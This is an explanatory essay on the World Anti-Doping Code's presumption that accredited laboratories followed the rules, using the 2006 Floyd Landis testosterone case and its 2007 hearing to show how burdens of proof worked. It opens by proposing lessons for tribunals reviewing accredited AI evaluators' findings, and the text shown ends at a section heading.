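# The presumption that doping laboratories followed the rules, the Landis case, and what they suggest for findings by accredited AI evaluators

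## From urine sample to doping charge: who must prove what

Athletes in organised sport give urine and blood samples, which specialised laboratories test for banned substances. If an athlete disputes a positive result, the case goes to a tribunal, whose members are usually lawyers. They did not watch the analysis and few of them could repeat it, but they must decide whether to trust it. An athlete who loses the case can be stripped of a title and banned from competition for two years.

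The World Anti-Doping Code (the Code), the common rulebook of international sport, addresses this difficulty with a presumption. The tribunal presumes that an accredited laboratory followed its own rules, and the athlete has to prove that it did not. The most famous challenge to a laboratory under this rule came from Floyd Landis, the American cyclist who finished first in the 2006 Tour de France and lost the title over a testosterone finding. A tribunal could face much the same problem if an accredited evaluator found that an AI model had crossed a defined threshold of dangerous ability and the developer contested the finding. The tribunal would then have to decide how far to trust the evaluator's work.

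### The bodies and their documents

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) was established in November 1999. According to the International Olympic Committee's *Explanatory Memorandum Concerning the Application of the Olympic Movement Anti-Doping Code* (1999), the Olympic Movement could not regulate every aspect of the fight against doping alone, and the new agency was to bring it together with governments. WADA adopted the World Anti-Doping Code in 2003, and it took effect in 2004. WADA revised the Code in 2009, 2015 and 2021, and the next version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to its *2027 World Anti-Doping Code and International Standards Implementation Guide*.

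Anti-doping organisations bring the cases. They include international sports federations, organisers of major events and national bodies such as the US Anti-Doping Agency (USADA). Under WADA's *World Anti-Doping Code* (2003), each had to copy the articles on proof into its own rules without substantive changes, so that the same burdens of proof would apply before national and international panels. Athletes accept these rules by taking part. The chapter *Legal Constraints on Evidence in Anti-Doping* therefore treats the Code's law of proof as private agreements about evidence, which national law can limit.

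Most of the technical detail is in the International Standards, which sit one level below the Code. The relevant one here is the International Standard for Laboratories (ISL), which is mandatory. WADA kept it separate from the Code so that technical experts could change it quickly without revising the whole Code. WADA's *International Standard for Laboratories* (2026), the edition for 2027, lists nine earlier years in which the agency amended it. WADA also issues Technical Documents on particular matters, such as the records a laboratory must keep of who handled a sample. These become part of the ISL once issued.

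A laboratory needs accreditation before it can do this work. WADA's *International Standard for Laboratories* (ISL, 2004), the edition in force when Landis gave his sample, set out the accreditation process. The accreditation body of the laboratory's own country audits it against two standards. The first is ISO/IEC 17025, the general international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, which covers matters such as staff competence and the use of properly defined procedures. The second is the ISL, which applies ISO/IEC 17025 to doping control. To keep its accreditation, a laboratory must also perform well enough in WADA's proficiency testing programme. Anti-doping organisations must send samples to accredited laboratories or use another method that WADA has approved.

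### From the bottle to the hearing

A case from the Sydney Olympics shows the route a sample takes. On 30 September 2000 a German wrestler won his final and went straight to doping control. The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2000/A/310 L. / International Olympic Committee (IOC)* (2002) names him only as L. His urine went into two bottles, marked A and B, with the same code number. The bottles travelled in a bag with a numbered seal and reached the Sydney laboratory at 21:50 that evening. In the A sample, the laboratory measured 23 nanograms per millilitre of a breakdown product of the anabolic steroid nandrolone. The reporting limit for men was 2 nanograms per millilitre. Four days after the final, the laboratory opened the B sample in front of two German team doctors and found nandrolone products again. The IOC disqualified L. on 23 October, and he appealed.

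Under the 2003 Code, a laboratory's report that a sample contained a prohibited substance, or showed the use of a prohibited method, was an adverse analytical finding. When the A sample produced one, the anti-doping organisation checked whether the athlete had a medical exemption and whether there was any apparent departure from the standards that undermined the result. If it found neither, it notified the athlete, who could ask for analysis of the B sample, attend the opening of the bottle, and request the laboratory's documentation package for both samples. If the B sample did not confirm the A result, any suspension based on the A sample ended and the athlete faced no further action. If the B sample confirmed the result, the case went to a hearing, where both sides could call and question witnesses and the panel had to give written reasons.

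The last appeal goes to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), an arbitral court with its seat in Lausanne. A CAS panel can fully review both facts and law, so it can hear the scientific evidence again.

Liability is strict, so the presence of the substance is a violation whatever the athlete knew or intended. In most such cases, the prosecution therefore relies almost entirely on the laboratory's finding, and an athlete who wants to be cleared has little else to challenge.

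### The three steps

Article 3.2.1 of the 2003 Code governs that attack. It works in three steps.

1. The tribunal presumes that the accredited laboratory analysed the sample, and kept custody of it, as the ISL requires. The anti-doping organisation does not have to prove this.
2. The athlete may prove a departure, that is, a failure by the laboratory to do what the ISL requires. The standard of proof is the balance of probability: the tribunal must think the departure more likely than not.
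3. If the athlete succeeds, the burden shifts. The anti-doping organisation must then prove that the departure did not cause the adverse analytical finding, and must prove it to the tribunal's "comfortable satisfaction", a standard above the balance of probability and below proof beyond reasonable doubt.

The anti-doping organisation must also prove the charge as a whole to the standard of comfortable satisfaction, which WADA compared to the standard that most countries apply to professional misconduct. The athlete only has to show that a departure from the rules was more likely than not, while the organisation must meet the higher standard to show that the departure did not cause the positive result.

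Under the 2003 text, the athlete had to show that "a departure from the International Standard occurred" to rebut the presumption. The departure did not have to be serious or relevant, so any proven breach of the ISL shifted the burden of proof to the anti-doping organisation. WADA later narrowed the wording, and the 2027 rules of New Zealand's Sport Integrity Commission, in *Article 3*, require a departure that "could reasonably have caused" the finding.

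The tribunal presumes only that the laboratory complied with the ISL. Whether the athlete doped and whether the ISL sets a good enough standard are separate questions. The 2004 ISL gave athletes little room to challenge the standard, because compliance with it, as opposed to some other standard or practice, was sufficient to conclude that the laboratory had performed the procedures properly. Proof that better laboratories elsewhere took more care therefore did not count towards showing a departure.

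### Before 2003

Presumptions in favour of laboratories are older than the World Anti-Doping Code. The Olympic Movement Anti-Doping Code, which governed the Olympics from January 2000, already presumed that accredited laboratories had followed "prevailing and acceptable standards of scientific practice". An athlete needed convincing evidence to rebut this, while the laboratory had "no onus in the first instance" to show that it had done anything other than follow its customary practice. Not every sport took its disputes to CAS in this period. Athletics had used its own arbitration panel since 1984, and its federation decided to switch to CAS only in 2001 (Vedder, 2005).

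Under that benchmark, an athlete could in principle bring a professor to argue about what acceptable science demanded, without being tied to WADA's text. But no single document listed the laboratory's duties, so there was no straightforward way to prove a breach. In L.'s case, the Court of Arbitration for Sport said that a breach might be shown by, for example, a broken chain of custody, badly sealed containers, officials' failure to follow the collection procedure, or laboratory errors that called the results into question. L. pointed to discrepancies in the recorded volume, acidity and density of his urine, and complained that nobody had told him personally about the opening of the B sample. The panel held that any minor irregularity could not have affected the results of an otherwise valid test.

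American cases followed USADA's own protocol, which made that idea a rule. Minor irregularities did not affect a result unless they could reasonably be considered to have affected it. The Olympic Movement Anti-Doping Code also had a provision on minor irregularities, which came up in the case of the bobsledder Pavle Jovanovic, heard by CAS on 6 February 2002, days before the Winter Games in Salt Lake City. His samples had travelled to Los Angeles by commercial courier, and the collecting officer had written her home address on the waybill. Jovanovic argued that she should have given the address of her hotel in Salt Lake City and that the error was fatal to the entire test. The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2002/A/360 Jovanovic v/USADA* (2002) rejected the argument because it confused a good chain of custody with good paperwork about one. The panel added that even if the address was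 wrong, the error was a minor irregularity under the Olympic code and did not invalidate the test.

The 2003 wording looks more generous to athletes than its reputation suggests. WADA replaced a vague scientific benchmark with a written one and, for laboratory work, left out the exemption for minor errors. If a laboratory committed even a trivial breach, the anti-doping organisation now had to prove that it was harmless.

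### Why presume anything?

*Legal Constraints on Evidence in Anti-Doping* quotes a legal textbook by Murphy and Glover on when a presumption is fair: the presumed fact would, "in the usual course of events, flow naturally" from another fact that has already been established. Here the established fact is the laboratory's accreditation, and the presumed fact is its compliance with the rules. An auditor has already examined the laboratory's methods, so the tribunal need not do it again for every sample.

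In *CAS 2007/A/1394 Floyd Landis v. USADA* (2008), the Court of Arbitration for Sport panel gave the French national laboratory the benefit of the presumption only after finding that the French accreditation body had audited it in February 2006, five months before Landis's sample arrived, and had reviewed the method in question. An audit in February is better evidence that a laboratory can follow the ISL than that a particular technician did so on a particular day in July, which is presumably why the athlete may rebut the presumption.

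WADA's stated aims for the 2004 ISL were to ensure valid results and evidence and to make results and reporting uniform across all accredited laboratories. If each panel could decide what good laboratory practice was, the same analysis might convict an athlete in one country and clear another elsewhere. A presumption tied to one standard makes that less likely.

The presumption was probably also meant to shorten hearings, though neither the 2003 Code nor the 2004 ISL gives this as its purpose. The drafters were certainly concerned about cost. When defending strict liability, they quoted a warning from an earlier CAS decision that having to prove intent would invite litigation costly enough to cripple federations on modest budgets. Having to prove every step of every analysis would presumably do the same. Even with the presumption, Landis's first hearing took nine days.

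One objection to the presumption is that the laboratory holds the evidence. An athlete has to find the departure in records that somebody else made, and the ISL limited which records the laboratory had to hand over. The 2004 text, as the Court of Arbitration for Sport quoted it in the Landis award, did not require a laboratory to produce its standard operating procedures or general quality management documents to support a finding. The laboratory had to give the athlete the documentation package and little more. The low standard of proof for a departure, and the shift in the burden of proof that followed any departure, partly made up for this.

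### A missing signature

An invented case shows how the steps fit together under the 2003 text. A runner's A and B samples both test positive for a steroid. In the documentation package, her lawyer finds the log for a small portion of the A sample. One line records the date the portion moved from the cold room to the instrument room, but nobody signed that line.

At first, the anti-doping organisation need only file the two results and rely on the presumption. It does not have to call the technicians as witnesses. The runner cannot rebut the presumption merely by saying that laboratories make mistakes.

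So the runner points to the log. She must persuade the panel that the signature is missing and that the ISL required it. The log plainly shows that the signature is missing. Whether the ISL required it is arguable, because the 2004 ISL defined the internal chain of custody as documentation of the sequence of people in possession of the sample, and then stated that a written record of the date, place, action and individual "generally" provides it. The organisation's lawyer will argue that "generally" does not mean "always". If the panel nonetheless thinks it more likely than not that the laboratory had to record who moved the portion and failed to do so, she has shown a departure from the ISL, and she does not have to show that it made any difference.

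The burden now shifts to the organisation, which has to prove that the missing signature did not cause the positive finding. A missing signature cannot by itself cause one, so in practice the argument is about what the signature guards against, which is a mix-up or tampering while it is unknown who had the portion. The organisation calls the technician, who remembers the transfer. It produces door records showing that one person entered the cold room at that hour, and shows that the tube's code number was the same before and after the gap. Its strongest evidence is the B sample, which came from a separate sealed bottle, has a complete log and contained the same steroid. The panel is comfortably satisfied, and the finding stands.

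The organisation would not meet its burden if the technician had left and could not be traced, another athlete's portion had gone through the same door within the same minute, and the log for the B sample had a similar gap. The runner still could not show that anyone had switched the tubes, but the 2003 text would not require her to, because it would be for the organisation to show that nobody had.

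## How the laboratory tested Landis's sample in 2006 and 2007

Most of the arguments in the Landis case concerned two laboratory tests for testosterone, a hormone that every human body makes. These arguments are hard to follow without knowing what the laboratory did with the urine.

The first panel to hear the case set out the chronology in the American Arbitration Association's *Arbitration Award*. Landis gave the sample at about 5:55 pm on 20 July 2006 in Morzine-Avoriaz, in the French Alps, after Stage 17 of the Tour de France. He signed a form confirming there had been no irregularities. The bottles travelled by courier, helicopter and private plane and arrived at 9:35 that evening at the Laboratoire National de Dépistage du Dopage (LNDD), the French national doping laboratory at Châtenay-Malabry near Paris. The technicians knew the sample only as number 995474.

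LNDD reported an adverse analytical finding to the International Cycling Union (UCI) on 25 July, two days after the race ended. Landis learned of it on 27 July and asked for the B sample to be tested. LNDD tested it from 3 to 5 August, with two of Landis's lawyers and his expert, Douwe de Boer, present, and reported a second positive.

### The T/E test

Finding testosterone in an athlete's urine does not prove doping, because the body makes its own. Laboratories instead measure the ratio of testosterone to epitestosterone, a closely related steroid that the body also makes and that a dose of testosterone does not increase. This T/E ratio is about 1:1 in most people and reaches 2:1 or 3:1 in some. WADA set 4:1 as the trigger for further investigation. Above that, the laboratory runs a second test on the carbon in the steroids, or the ratio is compared with the athlete's results from earlier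 years. Earlier results matter because a few people have a constantly high ratio for unknown reasons.

LNDD measured the ratio by gas chromatography/mass spectrometry (GC/MS). A technician injects a small portion of the prepared urine, heat turns it into vapour, and a stream of gas carries the vapour through a thin tube several metres long. Some compounds stick to the coating inside the tube more than others, so they come out at different times. In LNDD's screening test, epitestosterone came out after about 14.3 minutes and testosterone after about 15.2. The mass spectrometer at the end of the tube breaks each compound into charged fragments, called ions, and sorts them by their ratio of mass to charge, written m/z. The result is a chromatogram, a graph on which each compound appears as a peak, and the area under the peak indicates how much of the compound there is.

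A single ion is weak evidence that a compound is testosterone. After the chemical treatment that the test requires, the main ion from both testosterone and epitestosterone has an m/z of 432. Bruce Goldberger, a forensic toxicologist who testified for Landis, said more than ten compounds produce that ion in abundance, including some unrelated to steroids. If one of those came out of the tube at the same time as testosterone, a technician monitoring only m/z 432 would count it as testosterone. Monitoring three ions makes this mistake much less likely, because the other compound would have to produce all three in the right proportions at the right time.

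WADA's 2004 standard distinguished between a screening procedure, which picks out suspicious samples, and a confirmation procedure, which identifies a particular substance. A laboratory could screen the T/E ratio using one ion, but to confirm the result it had to measure the ratio three times and meet a stricter rule on identification. Christopher Campbell, one of the three arbitrators at the first hearing, quoted that rule in his dissent in the American Arbitration Association case *United States Anti-Doping Agency v. Floyd Landis* (2007): when a laboratory monitors selected ions, "at least three diagnostic ions must be acquired". LNDD monitored only one ion, m/z 432, when it confirmed the A and B results, so the panel dismissed the charge based on the T/E ratio.

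The ratios were all above the trigger, but they did not agree. The first screen of the A sample, on 21 July, gave 4.9:1. LNDD rejected its first confirmation attempt because the internal standard, a reference steroid added as a check, gave too weak a signal. The next attempt gave 11.4:1. A second screen, on 25 July, gave 5.1:1. The three measurements of the B sample gave 10.9:1, 11:1 and 11.1:1.

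The jump from 5 to 11 in the same urine is less alarming than it looks. The panel found that some substance in the sample had interfered with the chemical treatment during the first screen, and that LNDD had repeated the screen for this reason. The ratio is also unstable when there is little epitestosterone to divide by. In an invented example, 44 units of testosterone and 4 of epitestosterone give a ratio of 11, but if the laboratory measures 8 units of epitestosterone instead of 4, the ratio falls to 5.5. WADA's technical document on these steroids acknowledged that samples with high ratios often contain too little epitestosterone to measure precisely, and in such cases it required only the testosterone concentration. The close agreement between the three B results suggests that the measurement was precise, but it does not help with identification, because a contaminant at m/z 432 would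 have been present all three times.

### The isotope test

The second test, isotope ratio mass spectrometry (IRMS), is used to find out where the testosterone came from. Carbon has two stable forms, or isotopes: carbon-12 and the slightly heavier carbon-13. According to the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *Floyd Landis v. USADA* (2008), manufacturers make synthetic testosterone from soy or yams, which are particularly low in carbon-13. Synthetic testosterone therefore contains less carbon-13 than testosterone made by the body.

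Laboratories express the proportion as a delta value, which compares the sample with an international reference material:

δ¹³C = (R of the sample ÷ R of the reference material − 1) × 1000

R is the number of carbon-13 atoms divided by the number of carbon-12 atoms, and the result is in parts per thousand. The reference material has a delta value of zero by definition. Steroids have negative values because they contain less carbon-13 than the reference material.

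A delta value alone cannot show whether testosterone came from outside the body, because diet also affects the value. The laboratory therefore compares a metabolite of testosterone, which is a compound the body makes from it, with a reference steroid in the same urine that doping with testosterone does not alter. Subtracting the reference steroid's delta value from the metabolite's gives the delta-delta value. Since both steroids come from the same person on the same diet, a large difference points to testosterone from outside the body.

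As an illustration, suppose that for every million carbon-12 atoms, the reference material has 11,237 carbon-13 atoms, the athlete's reference steroid has 10,967 and the testosterone metabolite has 10,911.

- Reference steroid: (10,967 ÷ 11,237 − 1) × 1000 = −24.0
- Testosterone metabolite: (10,911 ÷ 11,237 − 1) × 1000 = −29.0
- Delta-delta value: −29.0 − (−24.0) = −5.0

WADA's limit was a difference of 3, so this athlete would test positive. The two steroids differ by only 56 carbon-13 atoms per million carbon-12 atoms, which partly explains why the parties argued so much over small features of the signal.

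LNDD measured four metabolites: etiocholanolone, androsterone, 5-alpha-androstanediol (5-alpha) and 5-beta-androstanediol (5-beta). It used two reference steroids, 11-ketoetiocholanolone and pregnanediol. The technicians cleaned the urine of substances that might interfere, then divided the steroids into three fractions. The first fraction contained 11-ketoetiocholanolone, the second contained etiocholanolone and androsterone, and the third contained 5-alpha, 5-beta and pregnanediol. They added a marker compound to each fraction that comes out of the tube at a known time. LNDD therefore compared 5-alpha and 5-beta with a reference steroid from the same fraction, but compared etiocholanolone and androsterone with one from a different fraction.

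Next, the technicians ran each fraction through a GC/MS instrument to identify the steroid that produced each peak. This identification was separate from the one in the T/E test, and the single-ion fault in that test did not affect it.

They then injected the fraction into the isotope instrument. This has the same kind of separating tube, but the tube leads into a furnace, where each steroid burns completely and its carbon becomes carbon dioxide. The instrument measures the gas at molecular masses 44, 45 and 46. Carbon dioxide containing carbon-12 usually has a mass of 44, and carbon dioxide containing carbon-13 usually has a mass of 45, so the proportions of these masses give the isotope ratio.

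The isotope instrument burns each steroid before measuring its carbon, so it cannot identify the compound. The technician has to match its peaks with those from the GC/MS run. LNDD did this by comparing the order and height of the peaks in the two chromatograms. It also compared the retention times of Landis's steroids (the times at which they came out of the column) with those of the same steroids in a control urine run on the same instrument.

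Landis's experts argued that LNDD should have compared relative retention times (each steroid's time divided by the marker's) between the two instruments. The American Arbitration Association panel used an example to explain why these need not agree. If a steroid takes 10 minutes and the marker takes 5, the ratio is 2. Passing through the furnace delays both equally, so if the delay is one minute, the times become 11 and 6 and the ratio drops to 1.83. The instruments also heated their tubes on different schedules, and a run took 25 minutes on one and 45 on the other.

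### Correcting the peaks by hand

The last step is to calculate a delta value, and here the technicians had some discretion. The calculation requires a start and an end for each peak and an estimate of the background signal underneath it. Any background carbon dioxide left in the peak affects the result because it has its own isotope ratio. A sharp peak on a flat base is easy to measure, but peaks from human urine often overlap or sit on a slope. The software set the limits automatically, and LNDD's technicians then moved the start and end points and added or removed background points by hand, which is called manual integration.

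Simon Davis, the technical director of a mass spectrometry company and a witness for Landis, thought manual integration was an improper way to repair bad data. He thought a technician could use it to diagnose a problem, but should then fix the problem and run the sample again. Landis also objected that it was subjective and that some of the technicians had only a few months' experience. USADA answered that the technicians followed a mechanical rule, starting a peak where the numbers on the isotope-ratio trace began to rise and ending it where they levelled out. Davis tried to show the danger on a computer during the appeal hearing, but the Court of Arbitration for Sport panel observed that he had to put the peak limits in seemingly arbitrary places to obtain even small changes.

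The demonstration suggests that a careless technician would have had trouble turning a clean sample into a strong positive. LNDD's failure to save the individual corrections is harder to excuse. The laboratory kept printouts of the finished chromatograms, but nobody could later retrace each correction.

### The reported values

These are the delta-delta values that LNDD reported for the Stage 17 sample, as the appeal panel printed them.

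| Metabolite | A sample | B sample | Past −3.0 | Past −3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Etiocholanolone | −2.58 | −2.02 | Neither | Neither |
| Androsterone | −3.99 | −3.15 | Both | A only |
| 5-alpha | −6.14 | −6.39 | Both | Both |
| 5-beta | −2.15 | −2.65 | Neither | Neither |

WADA required a laboratory to report an adverse analytical finding when at least one metabolite differed from its reference steroid by 3 units or more. LNDD added a margin for its own measurement error. It had analysed a single pool of urine 30 times over seven months and estimated its uncertainty at 0.8 from the spread of the results. A value therefore had to be more negative than −3.8 to count, so that the true value would still be past −3 even if the measurement was too negative by the full 0.8.

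Only 5-alpha reached the −3.8 limit in both samples after the margin was subtracted, with values of −5.34 in the A sample and −5.59 in the B sample. Androsterone reached it in the A sample but not in the B sample. (The first panel's award gives the B value for androsterone as −3.51, apparently because somebody transposed two digits in one award or the other. Neither figure reaches −3.8.) The other two metabolites would not have been positive even without the margin. The finding therefore rested on one metabolite out of four, though the result for that one was well beyond the limit.

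LNDD's accreditation document of May 2006 stated the uncertainty as 20 per cent instead of 0.8, and the accreditation body corrected this in December. The mistake doesn't change the outcome, because the 5-alpha values would still be about −4.9 and −5.1 with a 20 per cent margin.

LNDD put a control urine that it knew to be negative through the same procedure alongside each sample. The control's 5-alpha value was about −1.6 both times, and Landis's values were more than 4 units further from zero.

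Cynthia Mongongu, an LNDD chemist, ran the isotope test on the A sample, and Claire Frelat ran it on the B sample. This followed the ISL, which required a different analyst for the parts of the work where the sample was open. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Technician defends Landis work*, Mongongu also double-checked Frelat's test. Testing a B sample guards well against a mix-up of bottles or a technician's one-off mistake, but much less well against a fault in the method, because the same laboratory applies the same method twice.

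De Boer's presence could have helped with that. At the end he signed a statement that the T/E testing had fallen short of WADA's minimum requirements, and that he had been unable to see the documents on the control urine and on the uncertainty. He listed no other fault in the isotope test and wrote that LNDD "worked in a transparent and professional way". But according to Frelat, he said he did not need to see the manual integration, and went to talk to Jacques de Ceaurriz, the laboratory's director, while she was doing it. His statement is therefore weak evidence about that step, which Davis criticised most strongly.

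### The reprocessing of May 2007

The isotope instrument had stored its raw signal, before anyone corrected the peaks, in electronic files. Landis asked for a recalculation from these files on newer software. Both sides told the first panel that nobody had ever produced such files in a doping case. The panel appointed Francesco Botrè, the director of a WADA-accredited laboratory, as its own expert to supervise the work, and both sides agreed to him. Landis later alleged that Botrè was biased because of his post, although neither side had taken the opportunity to question him about his report.

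The work took place at LNDD on 4 and 5 May 2007, with experts from both sides watching. The analyst was the one who had first processed the data, and she worked without consulting the 2006 documentation, so that she could not steer towards the old numbers. LNDD recalculated the results in four ways:

1. on the original software with manual integration, as in 2006;
2. on the original software with its automatic background subtraction;
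3. on the original software with background subtraction switched off;
4. on the newer MassLynx software of LNDD's second instrument.

Davis had asked for the last three. Botrè reported that the difference between 5-alpha and pregnanediol was greater than 3 in both samples under every method, and greatest on the new instrument. The etiocholanolone value never reached 3. The androsterone value was above 3 except in the A sample without background subtraction, where it was slightly below. The 5-beta value, negative in 2006, was slightly above 3 in the B sample under the first and second methods.

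The analyst did not reproduce the 2006 figures exactly, and according to Landis she tried more than 20 times. LNDD's staff told Davis that they had been unable to save the earlier correction points, but he maintained that the software could have saved them all. When the analyst repeated the manual method, the 5-alpha result came within 0.8 of the original in both samples. Only the B sample's result for 11-ketoetiocholanolone, the reference steroid for androsterone and etiocholanolone, differed by more than that. This reflects badly on a laboratory that claimed an uncertainty of 0.8, but it does not affect the result for the 5-alpha metabolite, on which the finding rested.

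More awkwardly, automatic background subtraction moved the control urine's 5-alpha value from −1.59 to −3.65 in the run with the A sample, and from −1.6 to −3.45 in the run with the B sample. Both new values were past WADA's limit of 3, so clean urine had become positive. On the new instrument, the control that had accompanied the B sample also went past 3. Landis argued that a sample whose value could move by 2 units could not serve as a control. Botrè argued that since the automatic calculation gave a false result for urine known to be negative, the manual correction was improving the signal. He called the correction "a scientifically sound process".

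Botrè's reading is the more plausible one, but it weakens some of USADA's evidence. If automatic subtraction can make clean urine look positive, then a positive for Landis by the same method is poor evidence against him. This makes the claim that all four methods agreed weaker than it sounds. Botrè reported a false positive in the control under one of the four methods for the A sample and under two for the B sample. The remaining methods, including the one LNDD had originally used, still put Landis past the limit without any reported false positive.

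The reprocessing tested whether the positive result depended on the technicians' manual corrections, and for 5-alpha it did not. It repeated none of the chemistry, so if the technicians had contaminated a fraction in 2006, or had failed to separate two steroids that came out together, the error would have been in the raw files and in every recalculation.

### The seven other samples

Landis gave eight urine samples during the Tour. LNDD had screened the A samples of the other seven for the T/E ratio, found nothing abnormal and had not tested them further. The isotope test cost as much as the entire screening of an A sample and took two days, so the laboratory had no particular reason to run it on samples that passed the screen. But a normal T/E ratio does not rule out doping, because a rider with a natural ratio of 1:1 could triple his testosterone and still pass the screen with a ratio of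 3:1.

On 27 December 2006 USADA announced that it wanted to test the seven remaining B samples. It argued that further results would help answer Landis's attack on LNDD's methods. Landis objected that no A samples were left to go with them, and that the technicians would know whose urine they were testing. In March 2007 a majority of the panel allowed the tests, on condition that the results could not count as a new adverse analytical finding. Landis's experts could attend, and LNDD mixed in three samples from other people to keep the analysis blind.

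LNDD tested the seven samples in April. Mongongu, who had tested the original A sample, did most of the work, according to the Los Angeles Times report on her testimony. Four samples, from Stages 11, 15, 19 and 20, tested positive for synthetic testosterone.

These results could only corroborate the Stage 17 finding, because there was no positive A sample for them to confirm. The A samples had passed the T/E screen, and nobody had run the isotope test on them. Landis would have had no second bottle to check a positive result. USADA accepted this limit and never charged him over the other stages, and the appeal panel decided the case on the Stage 17 sample alone.

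These tests had some value as corroboration. The technicians did not know which samples were Landis's, they used a newer instrument and newer software, and three of his samples came back negative, so the method did not give a positive for every sample he provided. But the same laboratory ran them, using the test he was disputing. An independent laboratory could have offered a better check, and in May 2007 Landis asked for the return of his remaining urine so that one could test it. USADA opposed the request, arguing that the urine belonged to the UCI under the cycling rules.

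## The first Landis hearing, 2007: three departures and one failed charge

Landis contested the finding before three arbitrators of the American Arbitration Association, which hears American doping cases before any appeal to CAS. USADA nominated Richard McLaren, a Canadian barrister and professor, and Landis nominated Christopher Campbell, a California lawyer and former Olympic wrestler. The two could not agree on a chairman, so the Association appointed Patrice Brunet, another lawyer. The nine-day hearing took place in a law school courtroom in Malibu in May 2007. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel strips Landis of his Tour de France title*, no other accused athlete had insisted on a public hearing and on posting the evidence online. Members of the public with legal or scientific training examined the documents and found flaws, many of which Landis's lawyers later raised.

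On 20 September 2007 the panel ruled two to one against Landis. The majority, Brunet and McLaren, disqualified him from the Tour and banned him for two years from 30 January 2007, when he had agreed not to race. Campbell would have cleared him.

USADA filed LNDD's reports, and the majority held that these were enough to establish a violation unless Landis could rebut the presumption of compliance. He alleged more than a dozen faults, and the majority accepted three as departures from the ISL: LNDD had monitored one ion instead of three, had waited too long between checks of its isotope instrument, and had corrected documents improperly. Only the failure to monitor all three ions caused one of USADA's charges to fail.

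### One ion instead of three

LNDD arguably did not depart from the ISL when it monitored only one ion to confirm the T/E ratio. WADA's technical document on identification introduced its criteria as "examples of acceptable criteria", which suggests that a laboratory could choose others. LNDD's ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation also covered the procedure as its technicians had carried it out. And since everybody's urine contains testosterone, perhaps one ion was enough to find it.

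The panel rejected all of this. The sentence about three ions used the word "must", and if WADA had wanted to exempt natural substances, it should have written that more clearly. ISO/IEC 17025 governs only what the ISL and its Technical Documents leave open, so accreditation under it could not excuse a breach of a specific WADA rule.

That last point is a problem for the presumption, which rests on the auditors' work. The auditors had accredited a method that broke WADA's rules, and it took a defence costing the athlete more than $2 million to establish this.

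The burden then shifted to USADA, which had to prove that monitoring one ion had not caused the finding. Landis argued that USADA had offered no evidence of this, and the panel held, in a single sentence, that USADA had not met its burden. USADA probably could not have met it with the existing results, because LNDD had tested the B sample in the same way and so could not rule out a contaminant with the same ion.

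The panel dismissed the charge because nobody had shown that the departure was harmless, which is how the 2003 rule was meant to work. It was careful not to find that Landis's ratio was normal.

### Why the isotope charge survived

USADA's charge letter had described the isotope result as conclusive and the T/E ratio as further corroboration. The majority treated them as two separate allegations, either of which could support a ban. CAS had already taken this view in *Susin v. FINA*, a swimming case. The B sample's T/E ratio in that case was unreliable because bacteria might have degraded the urine, and the panel found a violation on the isotope test alone.

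The fault in the T/E confirmation did not invalidate the isotope test. LNDD ran the isotope test only because the T/E ratio was high, but that ratio came from the earlier screening test, for which one ion was enough.

### A check five days late

An isotope instrument is linear if it gives the same isotope ratio for a steroid however much of the steroid is present. LNDD's operating procedure required the laboratory to check linearity every month. The laboratory did so on 26 June, 31 July and 25 September 2006, and USADA admitted that the checks had not been monthly. The majority took a month to be 30 days, so the 35-day gap between the June and July checks was too long.

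The ISL did not mention linearity, so the majority relied on ISO/IEC 17025 to find a departure. The ISL deferred to that standard on anything it did not cover, and LNDD's operating procedures were part of its accreditation under the standard. Breaking the laboratory's own procedure could therefore be a departure from the ISL.

This reading is generous to athletes, but section 7.1 of the ISL weakens it. That section stated that the ISL's references to ISO requirements had "no applicability to any adjudication of any specific Adverse Analytical Finding". USADA had relied on it when resisting Landis's requests for documents. The majority quoted it in describing that dispute but never reconciled it with the ruling on linearity. The reading also has the odd effect that a laboratory whose own procedures require monthly checks gives athletes more to challenge than one whose procedures require quarterly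 checks. In practice, few athletes could use the point, because they had no right to see the operating procedures.

USADA now had to prove that the late check was harmless, and it had good evidence. The June check was about four weeks before the A sample's isotope test, and the July check was about a week after that test and four days before the B sample's. Both showed that the instrument was linear. J. Thomas Brenna, a Cornell professor who testified for USADA, said that any problem on the day would also have appeared in the control results. Wolfram Meier-Augenstein, an expert for Landis, conceded that one of those controls, a solution of steroids with known isotope values, showed the instrument working perfectly well. Brenna added that the peaks for 5-alpha and its reference steroid were of similar intensity. A non-linear instrument would have distorted both values by about the same amount,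 and most of the error would have cancelled out when the laboratory subtracted one from the other.

The majority also relied on the May 2007 reprocessing, in which newer software again gave a positive result. This argument was much weaker, because any error from a non-linear instrument would already have been in the recorded files.

Landis had two further complaints about linearity. His experts used peak areas to calculate that LNDD had not checked the instrument at intensities as low as that of Landis's 5-alpha peak, but the majority preferred peak height, which the instrument's manual used. Simon Davis produced a manufacturer's specification with a limit of 0.3, whereas LNDD's procedure allowed 0.7. However, the specification arrived at the close of the hearing and described a newer version of the instrument.

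The majority concluded that USADA had shown the departure to be harmless "on the balance of probabilities as required by Article 18", the cycling rule that copied the Code's presumption. This appears to be the wrong standard. Weston (2010), in *Doping Control, Mandatory Arbitration, and Process Dangers for Accused Athletes*, reads the 2003 Code as requiring the anti-doping organisation to prove harmlessness to the panel's comfortable satisfaction, a higher standard that the majority had set out for USADA's case as a whole. The evidence on linearity would probably have met the higher standard anyway. In a closer case, such a mistake could decide the result, because much of what an athlete gains by proving a departure is that the organisation must then meet the higher standard.

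### Crossings-out and a wrong number

WADA's document on the chain of custody also required analysts to correct laboratory records by drawing a single line through the mistake, then initialing and dating the change, so that the original entry stayed legible. Landis alleged 39 errors in LNDD's documentation package. The majority did not go through them all, but it found improper crossings-out, missing initials and dates, and a page with the wrong sample number. It held that these were departures and that the burden had shifted.

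The majority held that USADA needed to show only that LNDD had handled and tested Landis's urine throughout and that the documents related to it. USADA pointed out that the correct number appeared every time the sample went onto an instrument. LNDD also produced its reports on two other athletes' samples whose numbers came up in the dispute. Both were negative, so mixing up Landis's sample with either one would not explain a positive result. The majority accepted this and added that the errors concerned the T/E test, which it had already thrown out.

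The majority then warned that the corrections reflected "sloppy practice" and that, if it continued, a similar error might lead to the dismissal of a future case. It is not clear how, since a laboratory's earlier sloppiness does not make a particular crossing-out more harmful. The majority may have meant that a panel would lose patience, but the Code did not provide for dismissal on that ground.

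### Better practice elsewhere

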